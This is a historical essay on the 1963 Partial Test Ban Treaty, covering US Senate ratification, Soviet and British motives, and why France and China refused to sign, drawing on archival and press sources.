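General Earle Wheeler, the head of the army, told the hearings that the safeguards would add to an already large military budget. Senator George Aiken asked McNamara whether the treaty might at least help hold the budget steady, and McNamara said no. Senator George McGovern supported the treaty but complained that Kennedy had given so many assurances that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it "so that we can accelerate the arms race".

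The safeguards seem to have reassured at least some senators. The Democrat and Chronicle (1963), a newspaper in Rochester, New York, reported that the secretary of state, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission all described them as national policy, though Stennis's subcommittee still demanded a detailed plan. In September Kennedy wrote to the Senate's two party leaders to answer worries that ratification would breed complacency, or "euphoria". Senator Vance Hartke's reasons for voting yes included Kennedy's promise to keep testing underground and the chance that the treaty would save infants from death and disability caused by fallout.

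With 99 senators voting, 34 could have blocked the treaty, but only 19 voted against it. Stone thought the Chiefs could have found the other 15 votes had they fought it. Nobody can know whether he was right, but in August Kennedy could not have known that he would win by so much.

### Why did Khrushchev accept?

In the debate on 11 September, Fulbright gave five reasons why the Soviet leaders might have accepted the treaty. The tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced their scientists that they had reached a "rough technical parity" with the Americans in many critical areas. The Cuban missile crisis had sobered them, and the quarrel with China had deepened. They wanted to move resources from weapons into farming and consumer goods. Like the Americans, they also did not want other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. He admitted that the first reason was speculative, as were most of the others.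 He was also defending the treaty, and needed to show that the Soviets had reasons to keep it.

Parity best explains what Khrushchev was willing to give up. It fits his statements, in September 1962 and again at the opening meeting in Moscow, that there had been enough tests. It also fits the Chiefs' list of things the Soviets probably already knew. But this was parity in knowledge, not in weapons. By Time's count, the United States had 344 land-based intercontinental missiles in August 1963. The Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which Stone cites, credited the Soviet Union with 75 or more at the start of the year. (Stone puts the American lead at more than six to one, but he compares the Soviet figure with an American total that includes missiles on submarines.) A country that far behind in missiles probably gained more by building them than by testing bigger warheads.

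Saving money explains the treaty less well, though it fits Khrushchev's wider aims. In Moscow he asked for a freeze on military budgets at 1963 levels, according to a Harriman telegram described in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He wanted to raise living standards, and he spoke publicly that July about what socialism gives people. Roger Hilsman, then a State Department official, thought the demands of arms, space, consumers and foreign aid had driven Khrushchev first to put missiles in Cuba and later to accept the ban. But the treaty did not cut budgets, and it pushed his scientists towards underground tests, which were more expensive. A ban on all tests would have saved more money, and he had already refused one rather than admit inspectors.

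The Soviet quarrel with China best explains the timing. Khrushchev offered a limited ban on 2 July, three days before Soviet and Chinese party leaders met in Moscow to discuss their dispute. On 14 July, during those talks, the Soviet party published an open letter attacking the Chinese position on war and peace, and the next day Harriman and his British colleague met Khrushchev. Morton Halperin and Dwight Perkins, two Harvard scholars whom Stone quotes, thought the Soviets clearly gave the test ban more attention than the Chinese talks and probably meant this as a slap at the Chinese. By July 1963 Khrushchev had less friendship with Beijing to lose, and an agreement with Washington would show that his policy of coexistence worked. But the quarrel does not explain why the treaty still allowed underground tests.

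The Soviet government later defended the treaty much as McNamara had. In a reply to Chinese criticism, which Fulbright read to the Senate, it pointed out that the treaty did not stop it from testing underground or enlarging its stockpile. This shows at least that the Soviet leaders wanted the option of testing underground, though they had so far conducted only two such tests.

### Britain and the Nevada site

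Britain had not tested in the open air since September 1958. An agreement signed in July 1958 allowed it to share weapon designs with the United States, and in December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell it Polaris missiles, so it no longer needed to work everything out for itself. When its designers needed a test, they carried it out in Nevada.

The treaty did not affect that arrangement, because Article I does not forbid a party to host another state's contained underground test. Britain could therefore sign without giving up any testing it was then doing, as long as the Americans kept hosting its tests.

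Macmillan had reasons to want the treaty apart from whether it suited British weapon designers. In September 1961, six months before Britain's first underground test, he had joined Kennedy in proposing an end to atmospheric tests, and he had pressed two American presidents for an agreement. He faced the same public fear of fallout as they did, and Britain could not afford a long testing race. His wish for a ban is hard to separate from Britain's lack of need for the banned tests.

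### Was the treaty a victory in the arms race?

Stone argued that Kennedy's officials had sold the treaty to the Senate and the military "not as a victory against the arms race but as a victory in it". He quoted McNamara on superiority and on his plan, announced at the same hearing, to increase American missiles from about 500 to more than 1,700 by 1966. He also quoted Sorensen, who wrote that even a limited ban required the Soviets to accept "permanent American superiority in nuclear weapons". Stone thought the safeguards had proved more significant than the treaty. He believed Kennedy could have had wider arms talks, since Khrushchev was eager for them, and concluded that Kennedy kept Harriman to a narrow bargain because that was all he wanted. The treaty also made it harder for other countries to build a bomb, and Stone concluded that it kept the United States the "senior firm in the world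 atomic oligopoly".

Stone was right about how the treaty was sold. Kennedy's (1963) *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, sent with the text on 8 August, called it the first concrete result of eighteen years of American efforts to limit the arms race. Five days later McNamara assured the senators that it would maintain American superiority, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*, a digest of the day's news. But Stone misread the third safeguard as a promise to abandon the treaty whenever the military thought it necessary. The safeguard promised only the means to resume atmospheric tests, and the right to withdraw was already in Article IV.

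McNamara needed the votes of doubtful senators who cared about superiority, so he talked about superiority. His argument is therefore poor evidence of why the negotiators chose their terms. What the American government asked for when it had a choice is better evidence of whether advantage decided which tests to ban.

For years the United States sought a comprehensive ban and offered the limited one as a fallback. Fulbright dated that offer to 1959, before most of the American underground tests. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Joint Chiefs, who had no reason to favor the treaty, wrote that a ban which left out underground tests no longer needed on-site verification. By McNamara's own account, the advantage he described would have been greater under a full ban. In April the Joint Chiefs had reported that supporters of the comprehensive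 ban were already arguing that it would let the United States "hold its nuclear technological superiority".

Fallout, the public's main complaint, explains the rest. One senator, who distrusted the treaty and described the country as "blackjacked" into approving it, still said he would probably vote for it. Eighty-six nations had already signed, he said, and rejecting it would dash their hopes and damage America's claim to moral leadership. Stone thought that fear of strontium-90 in milk had given the peace movement its strength, and that public support disappeared once atmospheric testing stopped.

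This reply is strong, but it makes verification sound more neutral than it was. American officials had insisted on more than three inspections partly because they feared the Senate, and some of the senators they feared thought any halt to testing was dangerous. In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors watch airfields and railway junctions in the East to guard against surprise attack, but he would not allow any inspections for underground tests. He may have objected more to roving teams than to fixed posts, or he may have wanted to keep testing.

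The military's attitude had changed too. In the 1950s, according to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials held that the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. By 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept a ban on atmospheric tests, provided that the weapons laboratories went on testing underground. This change mattered even if nobody planned the treaty as a way to stay ahead. A proposal to end all American testing had to get past the Chiefs, the laboratories, their allies in the Senate and Khrushchev, and only the limited ban got past them all.

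### How much each country gave up

The United States no longer needed most of the tests it gave up. It could develop new warheads underground, and its generals had little use for the giant bombs that it could not test there. But it had no good substitute for tests of whether its silos would survive an attack, how a high-altitude nuclear explosion blinds radar, or whether a complete missile with a live warhead would work. This judgment is fairly secure because supporters and opponents agreed on nearly all of these losses and disagreed only about their importance. McNamara and Taylor knowingly accepted the losses in exchange for slowing the Soviets down and the promise of more underground tests.

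The Soviet Union had finished with atmospheric tests only for the time being. It had almost no underground programme, but its recent atmospheric tests had produced a great deal of data, including on the very large weapons in which it led. Giving up these tests therefore did it little harm in 1963, but would do more as its weapons changed and the data aged, unless it learned to test underground. This judgment is less certain, since it depends on Khrushchev's remarks and on what his rivals believed he knew.

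Britain had not tested in the atmosphere for almost five years when it gave up such tests. It had replaced them with American weapon designs and tests at the Nevada site, and it would have had no other site ready if Washington had ever closed that one to it.

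## Why did France refuse to sign?

Britain could give up atmospheric tests because the United States supplied it with weapon designs and a place to test underground, but France had no such arrangement. It had exploded its first bomb only in February 1960, it did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, and its test sites were in Algeria, which had become independent in July 1962. On 25 July 1963 Kennedy wrote to President Charles de Gaulle, asking him to wait and hinting at American help. De Gaulle rejected the treaty at a press conference four days later, a week before the three powers signed it.

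### What de Gaulle said

De Gaulle's main complaint was that the treaty disarmed nobody. He said the signers had not renounced the use of nuclear weapons, so the agreement "has not lifted the atomic menace which weighs on the world" (Associated Press translation, Michigan Daily, 1963). He did not object to the three powers stopping their own tests, and he called the treaty harmless. Time's *Cold War* quotes him as saying that it could not inconvenience anybody, "and in any case, not us".

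De Gaulle also insisted that without its own nuclear weapons France would "bid goodby forever to security and independence". He said he would change his mind if the Americans and the Russians destroyed theirs and banned new ones, and he promised to call a meeting on disarmament before the end of the year. According to Time, he knew there was almost no chance of success. He complained that the "Anglo-Saxons" and the Soviets were settling European questions without Europeans. He was talking about Khrushchev's non-aggression pact, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had just written the test ban without France.

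In these reports de Gaulle did not accuse the leaders of banning only what they no longer needed, but his diplomats came closer to doing so. The French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963), sent to every French embassy on 7 October, listed arguments to use if anybody raised the subject. The diplomats wrote that the treaty let the nuclear states go on improving their weapons underground and adding to their stocks, and that its most obvious effect was to "crystallise" American and Soviet armaments at their present level. These claims conflict, since a state that may enlarge its stock is not frozen at any level. The treaty might instead have frozen the ranking of the nuclear powers.

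A later passage in the circular is clearer. In it, the diplomats wrote that the Americans and the Russians had tested so many weapons, and such powerful ones, that they could stop atmospheric tests without endangering their security. They were arguing that neither country would have a good reason to start again just because France tested, but the passage amounts to the charge that the two countries banned a method they had outgrown.

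People with no wish to help de Gaulle accepted part of his argument. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, said he had expected France to refuse because it was "a long way behind" the three nuclear powers. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy who regretted the refusal conceded that the treaty to some extent confirmed the superiority of the two biggest powers, though he still thought it was an important step towards peace.

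De Gaulle's government had raised its objection at least two years before the treaty. In July 1961 his foreign minister, Couve de Murville (1961), told the French ambassador in Washington that France could not consider stopping tests unless the other powers converted their existing stocks to peaceful uses. The French Foreign Ministry's *Position française sur le désarmement* (1963), a note from March, makes the same argument. So does the French reply to a protest from New Zealand in July 1963, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *France "Courteous But Firm" On Test Ban*. This consistency is only limited evidence that the objection was sincere, however, because France had been working on a bomb since the mid-1950s, and a policy of "no test ban without disarmament" had suited it the whole time.

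### What France still needed to test

France fired four devices in the open air at Reggane, in the Sahara, between 13 February 1960 and 25 April 1961. Later that year it began testing in tunnels under a granite mountain at In-Ecker, farther south-east. In *Why Experimental Nuclear Explosions?*, an English-language brochure issued shortly before its Pacific tests began in 1966, the French government explained that the Reggane devices led to the fission bomb carried by its Mirage IV aircraft, and that the In-Ecker tests gave designers the information they needed to continue.

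France could already test underground, although its engineers were still learning the method. On 1 May 1962 their second underground test, Béryl, broke through its seal and sent a radioactive cloud over the spectators, including two government ministers. By 1965 the engineers were confident enough to fire a device of more than 100 kilotons in the same mountain.

Finding a test site was a more pressing problem. Under the Évian accords of March 1962, which ended the Algerian war, France could use its Saharan test sites for only five more years. Local protests in 1960 had already ended a plan to test underground in a disused mine in Corsica. On 27 July 1962, three weeks after Algerian independence, the French Defence Council decided to build a new test range in Polynesia. France had therefore committed itself to atmospheric tests in the Pacific a year before Harriman went to Moscow.

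Losing the Sahara did not by itself force France to test in the atmosphere, since from 1975 it tested underground beneath the same Polynesian atolls. But testing there required drilling deep into the volcanic rock under a coral reef, thousands of kilometres from any industry, and in 1963 nobody in France had done that.

Above all, France lacked a hydrogen bomb. It planned to build a medium-yield device first, to keep its bomber force credible for a few more years, and then a warhead for submarine missiles. In the brochure the government claimed that Polynesia was the "only suitable place" to test them, citing its scattered population and its weather. It also reported that 37 of the 95 American atmospheric explosions in the Pacific, and seven of the nine British ones, had reached a megaton or more. The government published these numbers to make its own plans look modest, but they also show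 that the United States and Britain had learned to build hydrogen bombs through tests in the Pacific.

France could hardly have learned the same things from underground tests at In-Ecker, since even the United States did not test a megaton device underground until the late 1960s. A reduced-yield test of a hydrogen bomb is reliable only if its designers already know how such weapons behave at full power, and French physicists did not settle on a workable design until 1967. So in 1963 they most needed knowledge that the Americans, the British and the Soviets already had, and one of those countries would soon hint that it might share some.

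### Kennedy's letter

American officials disagreed about whether to approach de Gaulle at all. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McCone, the director of the CIA, described a discussion on 21 July. He told Rusk that de Gaulle would probably take a position on 29 July that he could not later abandon without great embarrassment, and he proposed reaching him before then through Gaston Palewski, the French minister for atomic energy. Rusk was unresponsive. McCone wrote that George Ball, the under secretary of state, had "a pretty stiff neck" about the French.

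In an early draft of Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle, which Ball quoted in a memorandum on 22 July, the United States was willing to explore ways to make "the necessary technical information" available "for your program". The text that reached the Élysée Palace on 25 July was vaguer. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy acknowledged that signing would deprive France of one means of learning about nuclear weapons, and wrote that his government would be willing to "explore alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He hoped they could solve the political and technical problems, and asked only that de Gaulle reserve judgment until the French, British and American governments had talked.

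The alternatives could have meant design data, underground tests in Nevada like those the British held, or very little. Kennedy wanted the offer to be vague. Charles Bohlen, his ambassador in Paris, warned that the "fuzziness" of the text might "arise to plague us" if the real offer turned out to be narrow. On 23 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, the president and his advisers agreed not to make the text more precise. They also cut a sentence about not dismaying the allies, because Kennedy thought mentioning the allies would be "a red rag to the General".

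At the same meeting, Kennedy asked Harriman to urge the Soviets not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign. Harriman was to tell them that if they did, Washington would have to say something similar about China.

### Ball's case against an offer

In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Ball opposed offering France nuclear technology in return for its signature, but he first set out the case for the offer fairly. The argument was that de Gaulle would not sign unless he got the technology that tests would otherwise give him, and that if he went on testing, Moscow might have an excuse to leave the treaty. It was also unfair to block the French after helping the British. Khrushchev already treated France as a nuclear power, and Kennedy had already offered France Polaris missiles the previous December. Ball granted that these arguments had weight, then gave seven against the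 offer.

Ball thought French testing would not drive the Soviet Union out of the treaty. Harriman's team believed that the Soviet Union badly wanted the agreement, and a French test would hardly threaten its "supreme interests", which was the condition for withdrawal. Ball also expected the world to blame France. The Soviet Union did stay in the treaty, although France tested in the atmosphere in eight summers between 1966 and 1974.

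Moscow would see American help to France as bad faith, and China would press the Soviets for similar help. West Germany worried him most. Washington was about to ask the Germans to sign a treaty that he thought would condemn them to permanent non-nuclear status, and at the same time it would be helping de Gaulle gain a privileged position in Europe. Germans became dangerous, he wrote, when they were isolated and had a grievance. Other allies would conclude that the best way to deal with the Anglo-Saxons was "to be beastly to them". Poorer countries would see white nations sharing the bomb with other white nations. Much of this damage would follow even if de Gaulle refused the offer.

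Ball's last argument bears most directly on whether the treaty served the leaders. He did not want France to have an effective nuclear force, because de Gaulle meant to use it when French policy differed from American policy. Delay and "mounting cost", he wrote, would push the general towards cooperation. Ball was arguing against an offer to France, not explaining why the United States wanted a test ban, and Kennedy did not entirely follow his advice. Still, a senior American official saw a follower's difficulty in catching up as an advantage in the week his government finished the treaty. Ball also hoped that a Labour government would give up Britain's deterrent if the French one was still struggling, but Labour kept the British deterrent after coming to power in 1964.

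Ball thought it best to wait, since a lone French objection would carry less weight once most of the world had signed. If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball wanted the first letter to state that France would have to assign its force to NATO on terms at least as firm as those the British had accepted for Polaris. He thought an outright refusal was better than a misunderstanding, after which de Gaulle would feel, "or at least pretend to feel", that the Anglo-Saxons had cheated him again. Kennedy chose the ambiguous letter, the option Ball had most clearly advised against.

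### Why the offer failed

De Gaulle did not reply. Macmillan had sent a letter of his own on 25 July, and on 1 August he told the House of Commons that he was still waiting for an answer, according to Hansard (1963). That evening Kennedy tried again in public, saying that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, the American law that controls nuclear secrets. That status would allow him to share nuclear information with France, which until then only Britain had received.

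He also made the condition plain. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reports that he recalled the Polaris offer and said that the British had placed their forces under NATO, but the French had found "that condition" unsatisfactory. He then said that "proposal" was a more precise word, though "condition" was more accurate. Time likewise understood that the United States would pass on nuclear knowledge if France accepted some form of shared deterrent.

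This was the one condition de Gaulle could not accept, since he wanted the bomb in order to be independent of the United States. In *Untying the Gaullian Knot*, the historian Martin groups the refusal to sign with two other French decisions of 1963, to withdraw the Atlantic fleet from NATO command and to block the alliance's new nuclear strategy. He traces all three to the French leaders' desire to protect the freedom of action they thought a great power needed. De Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk American cities to defend Europe, and a French force that answered to NATO would not have removed that doubt.

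It is not known whether de Gaulle would have signed if Kennedy had asked for nothing in return. In a second memorandum, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, Ball (1963) argued on 8 August that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would damage American interests in Europe and NATO. If Ball was right, no offer could have satisfied both governments. But Washington never made an unconditional offer, so his view of de Gaulle was never tested, and he had opposed an agreement from the start. According to *Time*, de Gaulle did not want to owe the Americans anything.

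Later in 1963 de Gaulle joked about the many countries that had signed. According to Time's *France*, he said that most of them had no means of testing, so asking them to sign was like asking people not to swim the Channel. The joke was fair to most of the signatories, and it explains why their example did not embarrass him.

### The Pacific tests and the court

France carried out its first Pacific nuclear test at Moruroa atoll on 2 July 1966. The French disarmament magazine *Damoclès* marked the anniversary with *Des décennies de mensonges et de désinformation* (2015) ("Decades of lies and disinformation"). Before the test, the government had promised to fire only when the wind would carry local fallout away from inhabited islands, and had said that Mangareva, about 425 kilometres away, was outside the danger zone. The French defence ministry later acknowledged that fallout from the test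 had reached Mangareva.

On 24 August 1968 France exploded its first hydrogen bomb, the 2.6-megaton Canopus, from a balloon above the neighbouring atoll of Fangataufa. By the depth rule, an underground test of that size would have needed a hole nearly 1,700 metres deep. By September 1974 France had carried out 41 atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, as well as five trials to check that a weapon would not explode by accident.

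Australia and New Zealand, which lay far to the west of the French test sites but still measured the fallout, took France to the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. They could not rely on the Partial Test Ban Treaty because France had never joined it, so they argued that general international law forbade a state to put radioactive debris on their territory without their consent. France replied that the court had no jurisdiction, since it had excluded matters of national defence when it accepted the court's authority, and sent nobody to the hearings. In June the judges, by eight votes to six, told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued, but France tested that summer and the next.

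On 8 June 1974 the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that the French nuclear programme was advanced enough to move underground after that summer's tests, and other French officials repeated this in public. On 20 December the International Court of Justice decided, by nine votes to six, that these statements legally bound France to stop testing in the atmosphere. The majority held that Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted and there was nothing left to judge. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked whether the tests were lawful and deserved an answer. The court therefore never settled whether the rule that the three powers wrote in 1963 bound a state that had refused to sign.

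France fired its first underground test in the Pacific on 5 June 1975, at Fangataufa. By then it had a hydrogen bomb, years of data from atmospheric tests and a way to drill into the atolls. Protest must have played a part too, since the court case, trade-union boycotts and a New Zealand frigate near the test zone had all made atmospheric tests more embarrassing. But the French government gave a technical explanation, and the timing fits it. France gave up atmospheric tests once it had a substitute, as the leaders had done before it.

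France never signed the treaty. By 1975 joining would have hardly limited its weapon designers, so their need for data cannot be the whole reason France stayed out.

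## Why did China refuse to sign?

Unlike de Gaulle, who thought the treaty harmless, the Chinese government thought it dangerous and tried to talk other countries out of signing. It set out its case in a statement on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators initialled the text, and defended it through the rest of the summer in a public quarrel with Moscow. China had not yet built or tested a bomb, so of all the governments that objected, it had the clearest interest in calling the treaty unfair, and it also gave the most precise argument for that charge.

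### The statement of 31 July

Some of the longest extracts in English are in the Taiwan Review's *Agreement to Disagree* (1963), an article in a magazine from Taiwan that despised the government in Beijing but quoted it freely. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and made four main charges:

- The three nuclear powers were "attempting to consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and to bind the hands of the countries they threatened.
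- By separating an end to tests from a ban on the weapons, they had made it legal for themselves to go on making, storing and using them.
- The treaty did nothing to restrain American preparations for nuclear war.
- The Soviet leaders had reversed their position and sold out their own people, China and the other communist countries.

China was wrong to speak of a nuclear "monopoly", since France also had the bomb, but its charge that Moscow had reversed its position was better founded. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), the Chinese quoted the Soviet representative Vasily Kuznetsov, who had rejected the Western draft of a limited ban in Geneva on 29 August 1962. Kuznetsov had objected that the draft "legalized" underground tests, with which the United States could go on improving its weapons. Khrushchev had said much the same in September 1961. In August 1963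 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, added that Moscow had told Beijing as late as June that the Western position was no basis for an agreement, which would mean that Khrushchev changed his mind within weeks.

The Chinese government also made a proposal of its own, which Zhou Enlai, the premier, sent to the world's heads of government on 2 August. In the text that the Peking Review (1963) printed, all countries would promise not to use, make, test, store or trade nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing ones, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and close the laboratories. A conference of every head of government would discuss this and four first steps:

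- closing all military bases on foreign soil and bringing home the nuclear weapons kept abroad;
- creating nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- ending all trade in nuclear weapons and in the data for making them;
- ending all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

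The last step would have stopped China before its first test, so on paper Beijing was offering to give up more than anyone else. But the first step would have required the United States to leave Japan, South Korea and West Germany, and Washington dismissed the plan as "sweeping and unrealistic". The Soviet government pointed out that China had compiled the plan from old Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently been calling illusions.

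Sinha (1964), an Indian official, judged in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* that China had proposed radical disarmament measures partly to justify building its own bomb when nobody accepted them. He noted that Beijing had never promised to give up making weapons in its earlier calls for a nuclear-free Asia. Sinha was not a neutral observer, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but later events support his judgment. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an article in the *China Quarterly*, reports that the *People's Daily* made it clear in November 1964 that China would not join any test ban then in prospect, even one that covered underground tests. It was fair to criticize the treaty for allowing underground tests, but that was probably not why China refused to sign.

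### Why China needed the open air

On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China with "new technology for national defence". By the Chinese account, this meant a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one, and Moscow cancelled the agreement on 20 June 1959. The Chinese government revealed this only on 15 August 1963, during the argument over the treaty. The Soviet government did not deny it, but complained that the Chinese were publishing defence secrets and giving a slanted account of them.

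In *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963), the State Department's head of intelligence, thought that Soviet help had been important to the Chinese programme until 1959 and had probably ended that year. He doubted that Moscow had ever meant to give much. He thought the worst blow came in the summer of 1960, when Khrushchev recalled the Soviet specialists working in China. The *People's Daily* put their number at more than 1,300.

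Without a Soviet bomb to copy, Chinese designers had to test their own device to find out whether it would work. They did so in October 1964 on a steel tower about 100 metres high at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and the device yielded about 22 kilotons. By the American depth rule, the same explosion underground would have needed a hole about 340 metres deep, which miners could have dug. The harder part would have been the sealing, recording and sampling, which the Americans had spent years learning and China would have had to master in time for its first bomb test.

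By 1963, no country had conducted its first nuclear test underground. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all begun in the atmosphere. India, which signed the treaty, showed in 1974 that a first test could be done underground, but it had eleven more years of other countries' experience to draw on. China hoped to test within a year or so, and signing would have ruled out the only practical way to do so. It could have signed and then withdrawn on three months' notice, but it would have had to explain the withdrawal to the Asian and African governments it was courting.

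Beijing had decided to build nuclear weapons long before it saw the treaty. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, told German reporters in May 1958 that China would make atomic bombs. In September and October 1962, and again in June 1963, the Chinese government sent Moscow memoranda protesting against its talks with Washington on the spread of nuclear weapons. Sinha quotes their warning that the Soviet Union must not "act for China" by promising that China would not make them. In October 1963 Chen Yi told Japanese journalists that, defence aside, China wanted nuclear weapons because they were "a mark of a first-class power".

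Taiwan's signature on behalf of China gave Beijing another reason not to sign. On 30 August the *People's Daily* wrote that Beijing would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap if it had signed too. Beijing had already refused by then, so Taiwan's signature can only have hardened its position.

### Moscow's answer

The Soviet government first replied on 3 August, calling the Chinese statement "impudent". It said that Soviet rockets protected all the socialist countries, including China. It answered the quotations from Kuznetsov and Khrushchev by saying that science and technology were developing fast, and that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". It did not say what had developed since August 1962, but in that time the Soviet Union had finished its largest series of atmospheric tests.

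NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reports the Soviet government's fuller answer, given on the night of 20 August. The Soviet government said the treaty had not freed the Americans to test underground or add to their stocks, because nothing had stopped them before. It added, in a passage Fulbright later read to the Senate, that the Soviet Union could do both as well. Moscow meant this to show fellow communists that it had given nothing important away.

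The first half of this is a good reply to the charge that the treaty "legalized" underground tests and stockpiles, but it does not address the underlying complaint that the same rule restricts some countries more than others. By saying that it remained free to test underground, the Soviet government confirmed that the big powers had kept a way to continue testing that China did not have.

Moscow also argued that China was not ready for nuclear weapons. It said two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy without making the country safer, because the imperialists would then aim more of their own at it. Hughes read this as propaganda meant for the Chinese people rather than their leaders, but thought there was "a large measure of truth" in it. China had only recently come out of a famine. Moscow's argument was a poor forecast, since China tested a bomb fourteen months later and a hydrogen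 bomb within four years.

The Soviet government's more serious argument was that it could not arm China while campaigning against nuclear weapons for West Germany. Leaders in Moscow feared a nuclear West Germany more than almost anything else, so they probably meant it. That fear also gave them a reason to want a treaty that discouraged new nuclear powers, as China alleged.

China replied on 1 September that the United States was ahead in underground testing and that this was the main point. According to the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), China also said it would make its own bomb even if that took a hundred years. Moscow answered on 21 September that underground tests did not matter much to Soviet security. It said its deterrent rested mainly on other kinds of weapons, in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

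These were almost certainly the very large weapons, which designers could test at full power only in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had done so in 1961 and 1962. It was therefore defending the treaty by arguing that it already had what atmospheric tests could give it, and that underground tests could not take away its lead. This supports the Chinese charge better than anything else Moscow said that summer.

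Two other passages in the same reply count against the charge. The Soviet government wrote that without the treaty there would have been more atmospheric tests that year or soon after, which suggests somebody still wanted them. It also cited estimates that each new series of tests endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. Even if the treaty suited the leaders, it would have kept strontium-90 out of milk in China and everywhere else.

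### What the Chinese said in private

The United States and China had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors met in Warsaw. On 7 August, the Chinese ambassador repeated China's public case against the treaty to his American counterpart almost point for point, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

On 12 August Zhou and Chen Yi received Raza, the Pakistani ambassador. According to the *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), the Wilson Center's translation of the Chinese minutes, Chen said China could not sign because "this treaty is targeted against us". He argued that making underground tests legitimate would create a nuclear and political monopoly, chiefly an American and Soviet one. He also feared that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India, which threatened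 both China and Pakistan.

Chen hoped that Pakistan would stay out of the treaty but did not insist on it, and asked it to attach conditions if it had to sign. Raza replied that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties, and that Pakistan would sign with a statement calling for an end to underground tests as well. Chen said this was rather good.

Zhou focused on the Soviet Union. He said that after the signing, Kennedy and Rusk repeated that the treaty did not affect the making, storing or use of nuclear weapons, while Khrushchev turned pale and said nothing. He described Khrushchev as a man who offered his right cheek when struck on the left. But Zhou also told Raza that if the United States attacked China, the alliance with Moscow would still take effect, whatever Khrushchev wanted. In public that month, Chinese spokesmen said that socialist countries could not depend on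 Soviet weapons.

Three weeks later, Zhou charged in a talk with visitors from Kenya that the leaders had banned what they no longer needed. In the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), he says that the three powers "already don't need atmospheric nuclear testing" because they have "the essential data". He said they had kept everything else. He also described Kennedy's approach to France as an offer of data in place of tests, though he left out the condition that had made de Gaulle refuse. Such an offer would let an American ally get by other means what the treaty denied to everyone else.

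Both conversations were private, but the Chinese were lobbying in both, so they don't prove what Zhou and Chen believed. Beijing had also already said publicly that it saw itself as the target. The CIA recorded that on 3 August the *People's Daily* had described the treaty as aimed at tying China's hands and had accused Moscow and Washington of an alliance against China.

### Did Washington aim the treaty at China?

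On 15 August a State Department spokesman denied that Washington and Moscow were working together to keep China from getting the bomb, and called the claim propaganda to distract from China's refusal to sign, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

Kennedy had hoped that a test ban would help to restrain China's nuclear programme. On 15 July, as the Moscow talks opened, he cabled Harriman that even a small Chinese nuclear force could be very dangerous, and that a limited test ban could help to check the spread of weapons. He told Harriman to find out how Khrushchev thought the Chinese programme could be limited or prevented, and whether he would act against it or accept American action. At his press conference on 1 August, Kennedy said that a nuclear-armed China might by the 1970s be a greater danger than any since the Second World War.

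Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. By Hughes's account, Khrushchev said in his private talks that July that one explosion would not change the balance of power, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union had the economic strength to build a nuclear arsenal. He even claimed that a Chinese bomb would make things easier for him, which Hughes considered bluster. He seems to have wanted to use the treaty against China in another way, by collecting as many signatures as possible so that China would be alone in refusing, according to an American report quoted in the State Department's history of the talks.

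There is good evidence that Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese bomb and thought the treaty might help, but much less that he or his officials chose its terms for that purpose. Washington preferred a ban on all tests and had offered a limited one as a fallback since 1959. American officials also had no reason to expect China to sign, and the treaty would not bind China unless it did.

Hughes wrote in September that the treaty "does not retard" Chinese weapons development, but "casts some onus on Peiping for pursuing it". The treaty banned helping other countries to test in the open air, which ruled out one kind of Soviet assistance, but the Soviets had stopped helping China some years earlier. The treaty's remaining effect on China was pressure from other governments, more than ninety of which had signed by late September.

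### From the first test to the last in the open air

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, said that China's aim was to break the nuclear monopoly and promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It cited the several dozen underground tests that the United States had carried out since the treaty as proof that China had been right about the treaty. It again proposed a world conference, but with a much smaller first step than before. The nuclear powers, and states about to join them, would promise not to use the weapons against each other or anyone else.

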